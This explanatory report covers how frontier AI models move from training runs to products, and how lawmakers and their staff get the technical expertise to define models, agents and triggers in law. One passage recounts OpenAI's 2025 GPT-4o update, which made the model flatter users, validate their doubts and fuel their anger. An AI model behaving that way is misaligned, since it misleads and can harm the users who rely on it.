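# Technical expertise in government and the regulation of frontier AI: how legislators can distinguish models, agents and products

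## How an AI model becomes a product, and how a law becomes detailed rules

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to *frontier models*, the most capable artificial intelligence models of their time, and to the companies that train them. As of May 2026, the European Union, California and New York regulated the development of these models but the United States federal government did not, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way. Each law sets its own test for which models count as frontier.

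Each law also has to name what it applies to. This is hard because one trained model can exist at the same time as a file that only its developer's staff can use, a chatbot with millions of users, and an agent that sends email on someone's behalf. Few legislators have built software, so they depend on their staff, agencies and outside scientists for the knowledge to make this choice. Anyone drafting such a law needs to know how a developer turns raw data into a product for sale, and how a government turns a bill into rules that a company can follow.

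### A year at an invented developer

Larkmoor is an invented company and 2027 is its invented year, but real developers take the same steps.

On 11 January Larkmoor starts a large training run for a language model, L-3. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a number that sets its strength. Those numbers make up most of the model's *weights*, the values that it learns in training and that, with its architecture, determine its output. They start out random. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this trillions of times. Engineers call this stage pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl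 and colleagues) says it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Laws often measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. L-3 has 500 billion weights and trains on 30 trillion tokens, so its pre-training takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In some designs only a fraction of the weights process each token, so counting all of them gives too high a figure. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 375 billion weights but uses 23 billion for each token.

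Machines fail during a training run of nearly eleven weeks, so Larkmoor regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's weights at one moment in its development. It saves one every 100 billion tokens and has 300 by the time pre-training ends on 26 March. Some developers save far more often. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the developers of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, released checkpoints about every 4 billion tokens. At that interval, six trillion tokens yield about 1,500 checkpoints.

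Each of Larkmoor's 300 checkpoints can run and produce text, well or badly, so each is a *model* in the ordinary technical sense of trained weights together with the architecture needed to run them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the same definition after a review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, though the exact boundary is still in dispute. Engineers who say "the model" usually mean one chosen checkpoint, but in a statute that doesn't specify further, the word could refer to any of the checkpoints or to the whole family.

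Engineers call the March checkpoint a base model. It continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, because many web pages look like that. From 29 March to 4 June, Larkmoor therefore trains its behaviour further, in a stage called post-training. Staff first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Post-training adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

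Post-training can be short. The K2 Team logged 13.3 days of it for its largest model, excluding the gaps between stages. Post-training can also involve several parallel runs. The team trained five specialist models from one checkpoint, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, then merged their weights into a single model in a few minutes. Some models therefore have no single training run, so a law that refers to "the" training run of a model does not describe them accurately.

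Larkmoor starts using L-3 before this work is finished. On 3 May it gives its engineers an early version, the May checkpoint, which they connect to the company's code and use to write and test software. This is *internal use*, meaning use of a model by its developer's own staff or software, before or without public release. Nobody outside Larkmoor knows that L-3 exists. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did much the same in 2026. It gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, about six weeks before a limited release to partner organisations. Before giving staff access, it held a 24-hour review, its first of that kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's internal infrastructure.

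The June checkpoint, which Larkmoor saves when post-training ends, is only a set of files. To offer it to the public, the company adds a chat window, a web search tool and a filter that blocks some requests. It also writes a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model at run time without changing its weights. Larkmoor's system prompt is two pages long and covers tone, forbidden topics and when to search the web. Together with the model, these parts form a *system*, which is one or more models plus the interface, instructions, filters and tools that let them take input and produce effects. This system is a *chatbot* because its main output is conversation with a person. On 22 June Larkmoor offers it to subscribers as Lark Chat. It is now a *product*, a system that users get under a name and terms and whose underlying model may change. *Release* means making a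 model or product available outside the company.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Everyday speech blurs the two, and a legislator who has used only the product has never used the model without those other parts.

In July, users complain that Lark Chat flatters them. On 20 July, Larkmoor rewrites the system prompt to discourage flattery. The product behaves differently the same day, though the model's weights haven't changed.

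On 14 September the company releases Lark Desk. It runs on the June checkpoint too, but it is an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on the results (what makes something an agent in law is less settled). An accountancy firm buys it and asks it to chase unpaid invoices. The software passes that goal to the model, which produces a line of text that amounts to a command to search the mailbox for invoices older than 30 days. The software runs the search and feeds the results back to the model. The model next outputs a command to open a spreadsheet, then a draft email, and the loop continues until the job is finished or reaches a limit. The model only turns input into output, while the software around it, which engineers often call a harness or scaffold, does the searching and sending. Larkmoor is the *developer*, the organisation that trained the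 model, and the accountancy firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system into use.

It is not unusual for two products to use the same model weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, with some of those filters lifted. A single product can also use more than one model. When Fable 5's filters detect a sensitive request in the chat application, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer. At launch, Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions.

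The last event of Larkmoor's year is the least visible. Over the autumn the company trains the June checkpoint further, partly on users' ratings of past answers. On 9 November it puts the resulting weights into Lark Chat without changing the name, the price or the chat window. Lark Desk keeps the June weights.

| Date (2027) | Event | Weights | Training total (FLOP) | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
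| 11 January | Pre-training starts | Random | 0 | Training team |
| 26 March | Pre-training ends | March checkpoint | 9 × 10²⁵ | Training team |
| 3 May | Internal use starts | May checkpoint | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | Larkmoor's engineers |
| 4 June | Post-training ends | June checkpoint | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Larkmoor's engineers |
| 22 June | Release of Lark Chat (chatbot) | June checkpoint | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Public |
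| 20 July | New system prompt for Lark Chat | June checkpoint | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Public |
| 14 September | Release of Lark Desk (agent) | June checkpoint | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Business customers |
| 9 November | Update to Lark Chat, same name | November checkpoint | 1.11 × 10²⁶ | Public |

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new post-training and all under the same name. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model markedly more flattering, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly eased the problem. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected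 the change to be fairly subtle.

### From a bill to detailed rules

A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes. In the US Congress, members and their staff decide what a bill should do, and lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn that into legal text. Committees amend the bill, both chambers vote on it, and the president signs it. In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft, and the European Parliament and the Council of member governments must agree on a single text. In the United Kingdom, specialist government lawyers draft the government's bills, and Parliament amends and passes them.

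Technical errors at this level tend to occur in the definitions and in the *trigger*, the event that makes a legal duty begin. Suppose a bill's drafters, thinking of launch days, require a safety report "before a developer releases a new AI model to the public". This wording covers Lark Chat's release in June but not the engineers' use of L-3 in May. It may or may not cover the November update, because it doesn't specify whether more training makes a new model. If the bill passes in that form, only another statute can change the wording, and that statute has to go through the same process and compete with everything else on the legislative calendar, which may take years.

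For this reason, drafters often put only the outer limits in the statute. Sun and colleagues, drawing on the literature on legal drafting, recommend that a statutory definition set the boundary and leave finer classifications to instruments that officials can revise without amending the statute.

A law becomes detailed rules mainly through the *agency rule*, which Americans also call a regulation. The EU uses delegated and implementing acts for this purpose, and the UK uses statutory instruments. A rule binds companies as a statute does, but an agency may write one only within the powers a statute grants it. A US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with its reasons.

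A statute might cover models that take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and leave the counting method to an agency. L-3 would be exempt if the agency counted only pre-training (9 × 10²⁵ FLOP), but covered if it also counted post-training (1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP). An agency that picks the wrong method can correct it by going through the procedure again, which often takes more than a year but needs no vote in the legislature. It can change a number in the statute itself only if the legislature has given it that power. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 statute, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and, as Sexton points out, also lets officials adjust it.

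Agencies also publish *guidance* explaining how they read the law. Guidance does not bind the courts, and an agency can replace it fairly quickly, but it cannot fill every gap in the law. For example, the Commission issued guidelines on who counts as the provider of a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act. Sun and colleagues note that these guidelines do not clearly define "AI model", and companies that modify someone else's model remain unsure how the Act applies to them.

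A *standard* is a technical specification, such as a test procedure or a list of agreed terms. Committees of specialists, many of them from industry, write standards for bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards are voluntary until a statute or rule refers to them, or lets a company use them as evidence that it has met a duty. A *code of practice* sets out steps companies can take to meet a duty that a statute states only in general terms. Independent experts drafted the AI Act's code for general-purpose models, with comments from developers and others. A developer can sign the code or show compliance some other way.

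Mistakes in these documents are usually in the details. A procedure that tests L-3 only through a chat window will miss whatever Lark Desk does with a mailbox. A committee can revise the procedure without asking a legislature, though reaching consensus may be slow. The bigger problem is that other people copy standards, and their copies keep the mistake after the committee corrects the original.

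Sun and colleagues trace one such case. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, described an AI system as containing a "model", which represents the system's surroundings, and an "operational logic", which turns inputs into outputs. In 2022 it simplified its diagram and put the label "AI model" where "operational logic" had been, but the accompanying text still defined a model as a representation. Its 2024 memorandum describes a model in five different ways. Over the same years, the ISO drew on the 2019 text for its own vocabulary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted its definition of an AI system from both, and the EU aligned the AI Act's definition with the OECD's revised one. The OECD had stated that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability". The AI Act,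 however, gives separate duties to the providers of models and of systems, so a vagueness that did little harm in a voluntary document now affects who must comply with which duties, and the OECD cannot change the statute by revising its own wording.

Courts interpret all of these texts and can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges in the United States decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Judges work largely from the evidence and expert witnesses that the parties bring, and an error in that material can end up in the judgment. Some cases already depend on the difference between a model and a system. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and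 colleagues, the court faulted them rather than the developer of the underlying model because parts they had added around the model had drawn out the obscene text. A higher court can correct a technical mistake on appeal, but once the highest court has ruled, correcting it usually takes a new statute.

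## What lawmakers know about AI, and whether expert help changes their decisions

Many of the members of Congress who vote on a bill's definitions and triggers have little first-hand experience of AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members and state governors told the news site Axios in September 2026 that they never or rarely use it. They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee and answered "Heavens no", and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said that a Google search sometimes "kicks off an AI thing" and that this was about the extent of his use. Their answers surprised Senator John Hickenlooper, who uses AI for everything. Representative Don Beyer, who is 76, went back to school for a master's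 degree in machine learning.

The reporters chose whom to ask, so their count can't be used to estimate the share of Congress that uses AI. It also measures use rather than understanding. Someone who talked to Lark Chat every day would never learn from it that Larkmoor's engineers had been using L-3 for seven weeks before the release, or that the company replaced the weights on 9 November, but a one-page briefing could teach both facts to someone who has never opened a chatbot. Using AI does teach people roughly what it can do and how it goes wrong, though what they learn depends on the product they try. Senator Tim Kaine said he mainly knows AI from a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong, which is a poor guide to what an agent running on a frontier model can do.

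Members also write little of their own bills. Their staff do much of the work, and many aides use AI heavily. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), which carries Washington Post reporting, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and aides. Staff use chatbots to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half are now in use. In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill, including the time stamp and the words "Claude responded".

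Most of the aides in those interviews did not know the House and Senate rules on AI. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told a House committee in March that staff in every training session say they feel behind and unsure what they are allowed to do. Each Senate office sets its own policy, and some forbid AI outright, according to VTDigger's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (2026). Staff, at least, use AI heavily, but this has not made them confident.

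The best-known evidence of lawmakers' ignorance comes from televised hearings. Rusbridger's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026), a column in the British magazine Prospect, describes a 2018 hearing at which Representative Steve King asked the head of Google about offensive language on an iPhone, which Apple makes. The same confusion in a statute would put a duty on the wrong company, but one bad question at a hearing is little evidence of what the staff and lawyers who write the text know. Rusbridger also asked ChatGPT how many of the 650 members of the UK House of Commons had the expertise to question AI companies. It named one, but a chatbot's guess is almost worthless as evidence.

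### Bills, lobbyists and staff

By mid-2026, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 bills governing AI that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), which doesn't say who counted them. Most bills die, and some may mention AI only in passing, so the total measures demand for drafting rather than its quality. In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft framework for frontier models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that aides now come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

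Companies are spending more to reach those aides. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with $16.5 million for Google and $26 million for Meta, by Transformer's figures. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no, 2026), a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The two companies spent almost as much in those six months as in all of 2025. They spent more than half of it, $3.17 million, in the second quarter, which *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) called a record. Meta still spends far more than either. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

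These totals come from public filings and are fairly reliable. But the filings don't divide the money by issue, so Meta's figure also covers privacy, children's safety, antitrust and everything else it lobbies on. They also don't record what a lobbyist told an aide, or whether the aide believed it. Some of what lobbyists say about AI is true and hard to find elsewhere.

The industry's election spending is much larger. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Better technical advice would do little to offset this spending, because it affects who gets elected and what they want,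 regardless of how much they know about AI.

The usual evidence that Congress lacks expert help is a 2016 survey of senior staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017) reported that 81% thought access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch was "very important", while 24% were "very satisfied" with it. About 130 people answered these questions, which were about policy in general and were asked six years before ChatGPT. The full results are also milder than these two well-known figures. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* shows that a further 44% were somewhat satisfied, and only 19% were dissatisfied. Staff were far less happy about time, with just 6% very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and consider legislation.

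A newer survey gives a more positive picture. Goldschmidt (2024), in *State of the Congress 2024*, asked senior staff nearly the same question between August and November 2023. It found that 32% were very satisfied with their access to expertise, up from 12% in early 2022, according to The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship* (2024). Goldschmidt credits a House committee on modernising Congress for the improvement. However, only 138 of more than 2,700 invited staff took part, a response rate of 5%, so a rise of 20 points amounts to about 28 people. The percentages also leave out neutral and "don't know" answers, which the 2016 figures include. The 24% figure is still best quoted with the newer 32%, though neither is about AI.

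### From a knowledge gap to a bad law

Those who worry about the gap think it first makes lawmakers dependent on companies and eventually leads to bad law. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) gives the example of a "virtual fence", a system of sensors, radars and cameras on the US border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011. Boeing built the fence without adequately testing the technology, and it didn't work properly. There was evidence of trouble by 2007, but apparently nobody raised it during oversight, and Congress seems to have relied on Boeing's testimony that the technology was proven.

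Most of the people who know AI best work for companies with a stake in the rules. Transformer describes companies sponsoring briefings that independent experts might otherwise give. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which designs the chips used to train most large models. Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but he considers its view of the rules on chip sales "prejudiced by their revenue strategy".

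Lawmakers who misunderstand a technology may then define it wrongly in a bill. In 2016 legislators drafted a bipartisan bill that would have effectively banned end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message. Privacy experts objected, and the bill did not advance. This sort of mistake is easier to make in AI law because the basic terms are vague, and it can happen without anyone lying. Suppose Larkmoor briefs a Senate office about Lark Chat. Its lobbyists will naturally describe the product, the launch and the tests before the launch. An aide who has heard only this will write a bill about launches and won't think to ask about internal use.

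A wrong definition can then produce a duty that no agency can enforce. If the aide's bill requires a safety test for "each new version" of a chatbot, Larkmoor can say that its November update was not one. The agency can't see the weights, and the bill doesn't require the company to report changes to them. An omission can do as much damage as a wrong definition. The Brennan Center cites a 2009 law that paid to digitise medical records but did not address how hospitals would transfer them to each other. The federal government invested $30 billion, and the omission slowed the work.

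This explanation is plausible, but the cases are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Kornberg and Kinsella want Congress to hire more experts and chose cases that support this, without comparing them with laws that Congress wrote on good advice. The executive branch bought the fence, even though it has many more engineers than Congress. The encryption bill's drafters may have fully understood its effect and thought that giving the police access to messages justified it.

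Haste also causes errors that look like ignorance. The political science dissertation *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) mentions West Virginia legislators who meant to give teachers a smaller raise but mistakenly passed the version of the bill with the full raise. Scientific advice could not have prevented this mistake, though another day to read the bill might have.

The Brennan Center also cites statistical studies. In one, bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. It's hard to conclude much from this, because sponsors who cite research probably have better staff, more seniority or less controversial bills, and any of these could explain their success. Passage also doesn't show that a bill is good.

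### Whether legislators need to know

Pallone and Kaine reject the idea that legislators must use AI before they regulate it. After his interview, Pallone sent Axios a statement saying people don't need to take heroin to know that governments should regulate it. Kaine said he has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgement more.

Pallone's comparison is a sound reply to the complaint about personal use, but it's about whether to regulate, which makes it less helpful to a drafter. Drug laws can rely on chemists for much of the rest, because a statute names a substance and a laboratory can test whether a powder contains it. AI has no comparable test, and even the boundary between a model and a system is still in dispute. Somebody, not necessarily the legislator, has to work that out before a legislator can rely on it.

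A deeper objection is that the main disputes about AI concern values. Two senators can agree on what a checkpoint is and still disagree about whether Larkmoor should need permission to train L-3, how much delay to accept for how much safety, or whether Congress should stop the states from passing their own laws. Engineers have no special authority on these questions. Goldschmidt's 2023 survey offers some indirect support. In it, 80% of Democratic staff strongly agreed that polarisation had recently defeated ideas that would otherwise have been uncontroversial, and 88% of Republican staff agreed at least somewhat. If polarisation can defeat even those ideas, technical advice is unlikely to be enough to pass a contentious bill.

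A majority that agrees on its values can still fail to get what it voted for. If it wants to cover internal use but the bill uses the word "release", the law will have a gap that nobody in the majority wanted. Someone who knew how companies develop models could have prevented that with a few hours' work. This is the best argument for involving experts in drafting, and it doesn't require them to decide what the law is for.

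### Experiments on briefing politicians

Political scientists have tested whether information changes what politicians do. Zelizer's main experiment took place in the lower house of an American state that he does not name. As an intern for the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus, he briefed 76 legislators one at a time on bills affecting veterans. He randomly chose four of 16 bills for each legislator, which gave him 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without one for comparison. Each briefing came with a short written report on the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost.

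Legislators cosponsored (publicly signed on to support) 8.1% of the bills on which they had no briefing and 13.5% of those on which they had one. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 9.6, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. This is a relative increase of more than 60%, from a low base.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which makes it the part of the experiment closest to the problem of AI definitions. Zelizer's briefings on the bill were critical of it. The sponsor then removed the error and called for cosponsors during the floor debate, and the bill passed. Among legislators who were not briefed on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Among those who were, the figures were about 16 and 17 percentage points lower. This is only one bill, Zelizer had not planned to study it separately,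 and the drop in cosponsorship could be due to chance. Still, a short conversation about the flaw seems to have made some legislators hesitate, even after the sponsor had corrected it.

The effect of the briefings depended on how sympathetic each legislator was to the bill's sponsor, which Zelizer estimated from how often they had signed the sponsor's other bills. Among the least sympathetic legislators, a briefing made almost no difference. At the average level of sympathy, it raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, and the gap widened as sympathy increased. Zelizer concludes that information increased polarisation because it helped people act on their existing leanings. This fits the view that values come first. It also suggests that a scientist who finds a flaw in an AI bill should take it to the bill's supporters, who have a reason to fix it.

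Information also spreads between legislators. In a follow-up that combined this experiment with a second one, legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague changed their positions nearly 80% as much as if they had been briefed themselves. This happened only with bills that reached a vote of the full house. Something similar seems to happen in Congress. According to a study described on an interview programme from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, when members joined a new committee in the middle of a term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. An adviser who reaches a few well-placed members may therefore influence many more.

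Veterans' bills are an easy case, however. Almost nobody opposes them in public, and only one of the 16 drew any "no" votes. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so Zelizer had no competition. An expert who briefs an aide on frontier AI may be competing with several others who visited the same week.

*Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than professional lobbyists or a passionate member of the public did. The paper extends Zelizer's work and is the most direct evidence that the source of advice matters as well as its content. This is somewhat encouraging for in-house experts, though legislators in state legislatures with few staff may be unusually receptive to help.

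The largest experiment, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), involved the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities at a national convention. The researchers invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. In the comparison group 32% did, and attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the average effect of an invitation was only about 4 points.

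This is a better outcome to measure than cosponsorship, because a government did something different and the effect lasted. But a Brazilian mayor can order the letters without persuading a legislature, and the letters are cheap and uncontroversial. A senator who learns that a definition is wrong has to persuade a committee, a chamber and often the other party to fix it. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that most changed their beliefs when they saw research results, but about a quarter did not.

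These experiments test single briefings. None of them varied the number or experience of a legislature's permanent staff, which is what reformers in Washington mostly want to change. Zelizer has one closer piece of evidence from the state he studied, which abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganisation. The committee had held hearings and worked with the state's veterans department. The typical House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills before the committee was abolished and 4.7% afterwards. Support for other bills didn't fall in the same way. This was not an experiment, and other things may have changed in those years, but the drop is what one would expect if legislators had relied on the committee to tell them which bills were sound.

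Nearly all these studies measure support for a policy rather than the quality of a law, which is a harder gap to fill. In *Talking Shops*, Zelizer (2022) tested group discussion in a legislative caucus and found that it raised support for the bills discussed but rarely changed the bills themselves. For someone drafting an AI law, the text matters most, and a briefing that wins ten more cosponsors for a bill with a bad definition makes things worse.

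### Relying on experts

The evidence supports a fairly modest case for expert advice. Politicians will listen to it, at least when they have no strong reason to resist, and it can change what they sign and do. Advice from inside the legislature has the advantage of being trusted. Kornberg and Kinsella cite a study in which congressional staff of both parties trusted the legislature's own research agencies, and even the most ideological staff trusted them twice as much as outside groups that shared their views. Congress closed one such agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who used to work for another such agency, told Transformer that legislators benefit from a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

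One objection to expert help is that the experts may work for the industry being regulated. Rusbridger points out that before the 2008 financial crash, the people who understood complex derivatives worked almost exclusively at the firms selling them, so a parliament that called in the leading experts would have heard from the industry. Legislators can also choose experts to suit their own purposes, with little interest in learning from them. In 2017, a House subcommittee held a hearing on climate change with three witnesses who doubted the scientific consensus, and a Democratic aide told the Brennan Center that Democrats responded by looking for the loudest scientist they could find.

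Expert help also raises a democratic objection, because voters can remove a senator who gets AI wrong but not the adviser whose definition the senator copied. Kosar calls Congress a legislature of amateurs and doesn't mean it as an insult, since its members are supposed to come from different communities and walks of life. An adviser helps such a legislature by explaining that "release" leaves out internal use. But an adviser who says that internal use is too harmless to regulate is making a judgement about acceptable risk, and a legislator without technical help may not notice the difference.

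The experiments that suggest experts are useful also give legislators a reason to be careful. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have influenced the mayors just as much. If so, the mayors were responding partly to a trusted organisation telling them what to do, and a company with a good reputation and a well-prepared slide deck could have the same effect.

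## Getting scientists involved before a bill is written

An aide who has to write an AI bill and knows no scientist to call can get a draft from an AI company. *I Want My OTA* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the companies' lobbyists are taking draft bills around congressional offices. One of these drafts would let the government stop a model's release or use only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause over $1 billion in damage. The Federation also offers dozens of its own policy proposals for free. An aide who copies someone else's text also adopts its definitions and triggers, and may not notice what they leave out.

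A legislature can instead run its own technology office, take scientists on loan, wait for an expert commission or consult the public. These arrangements differ in who picks the experts, who pays them and how long it takes to get an answer.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

The best-known attempt is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. In the 1960s, committees voting on large research programmes got most of their technical advice from the executive agencies that would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher, one of the OTA's founders, complained that Congress was "outmanned and outgunned". Unlike those agencies, the OTA worked only for Congress.

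A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Other members of Congress had no right to request one. The request went to a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, which set the office's policies and appointed its director. The board and the director could also start studies themselves. The 1972 act set these rules, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history last updated in 2020.

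Once the board approved a study, the office's staff worked out the questions and hired contractors for the specialised parts. They set up a panel of outside experts and interested groups, deliberately including people who disagreed with each other. Reviewers then checked the draft. The finished report described several options and their likely effects but did not recommend one. The full text went to the committee that had asked for it, and every member could get a summary. The office could also publish the report unless secrecy laws or the board prevented it.

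Because the report made no recommendations, the experts stayed out of decisions about values. A similar report on frontier AI might describe what each possible trigger for regulation would cover and what it would cost developers, and leave the choice to the committee.

The office produced about 750 publications over its life, counting background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Congress gave it $22 million for 1995, its last full year, and later took back $0.7 million.

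Supporters and opponents alike complained most often that the office was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more. If a committee had requested one on the day Larkmoor began training L-3, in January 2027, it would have arrived around July 2028, a year after the public started using Lark Chat. The office's staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice, which took much less time, but its reputation depended on the long reports.

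### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising a smaller government. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said that other agencies could do the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, though he told the House that the office had "done a good job". A proposal to move a smaller version of the office, costing $15 million, into the Congressional Research Service failed.

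Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. In 1984 it published a paper sceptical of President Reagan's planned missile shield. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but it refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of putting politics ahead of analysis, although it praised the office's quality controls in the same report. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said the staff could see that the shield wouldn't work as claimed, "so they said so". An AI office would face the same difficulty. Once a party has committed itself to the view that internal use is harmless, it will see a careful report to the contrary as partisan.

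The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that the office closed because too few members ever used it. This fits the rules on requests. Members who didn't chair a committee couldn't commission work from the office, so they had little personal reason to defend it, and it was easy to cut. The account is more believable because the Federation wants Congress to rebuild the office and would have found it more comfortable to blame the office's opponents.

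It also took the office most of a decade to earn the trust of both parties. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working inside it. Things improved when the board stopped getting involved in hiring and choosing panels. A new office would probably need some years to earn trust too, and legislators may act on AI before then.

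### The 2026 proposal to rebuild it

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House tried to do this in 2019 with $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*, Takano (2024) asked for the same amount.

On 29 October 2026, Takano and four other representatives introduced H.R. 10946 to revive the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. One of them is Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the draft framework for frontier models released in June. Another, Sean Casten, says in the sponsors' announcement that he is confident about judging energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise in cybersecurity (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).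 Even a legislature with more scientists would have gaps like this.

*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes a bill that would require the office to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses, and this one had about two months left before the session ended.

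A two-week answer suits drafting much better than an 18-month study. Two weeks is enough for an engineer to read a definition, try it on a few real products and list what it misses, but not for the balanced panels and outside review that gave the old office its credibility. The Federation cites research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that most efforts to make scientific advice more relevant, credible or legitimate weaken the other two qualities. An office that did both kinds of work would have to label its quick answers clearly as such.

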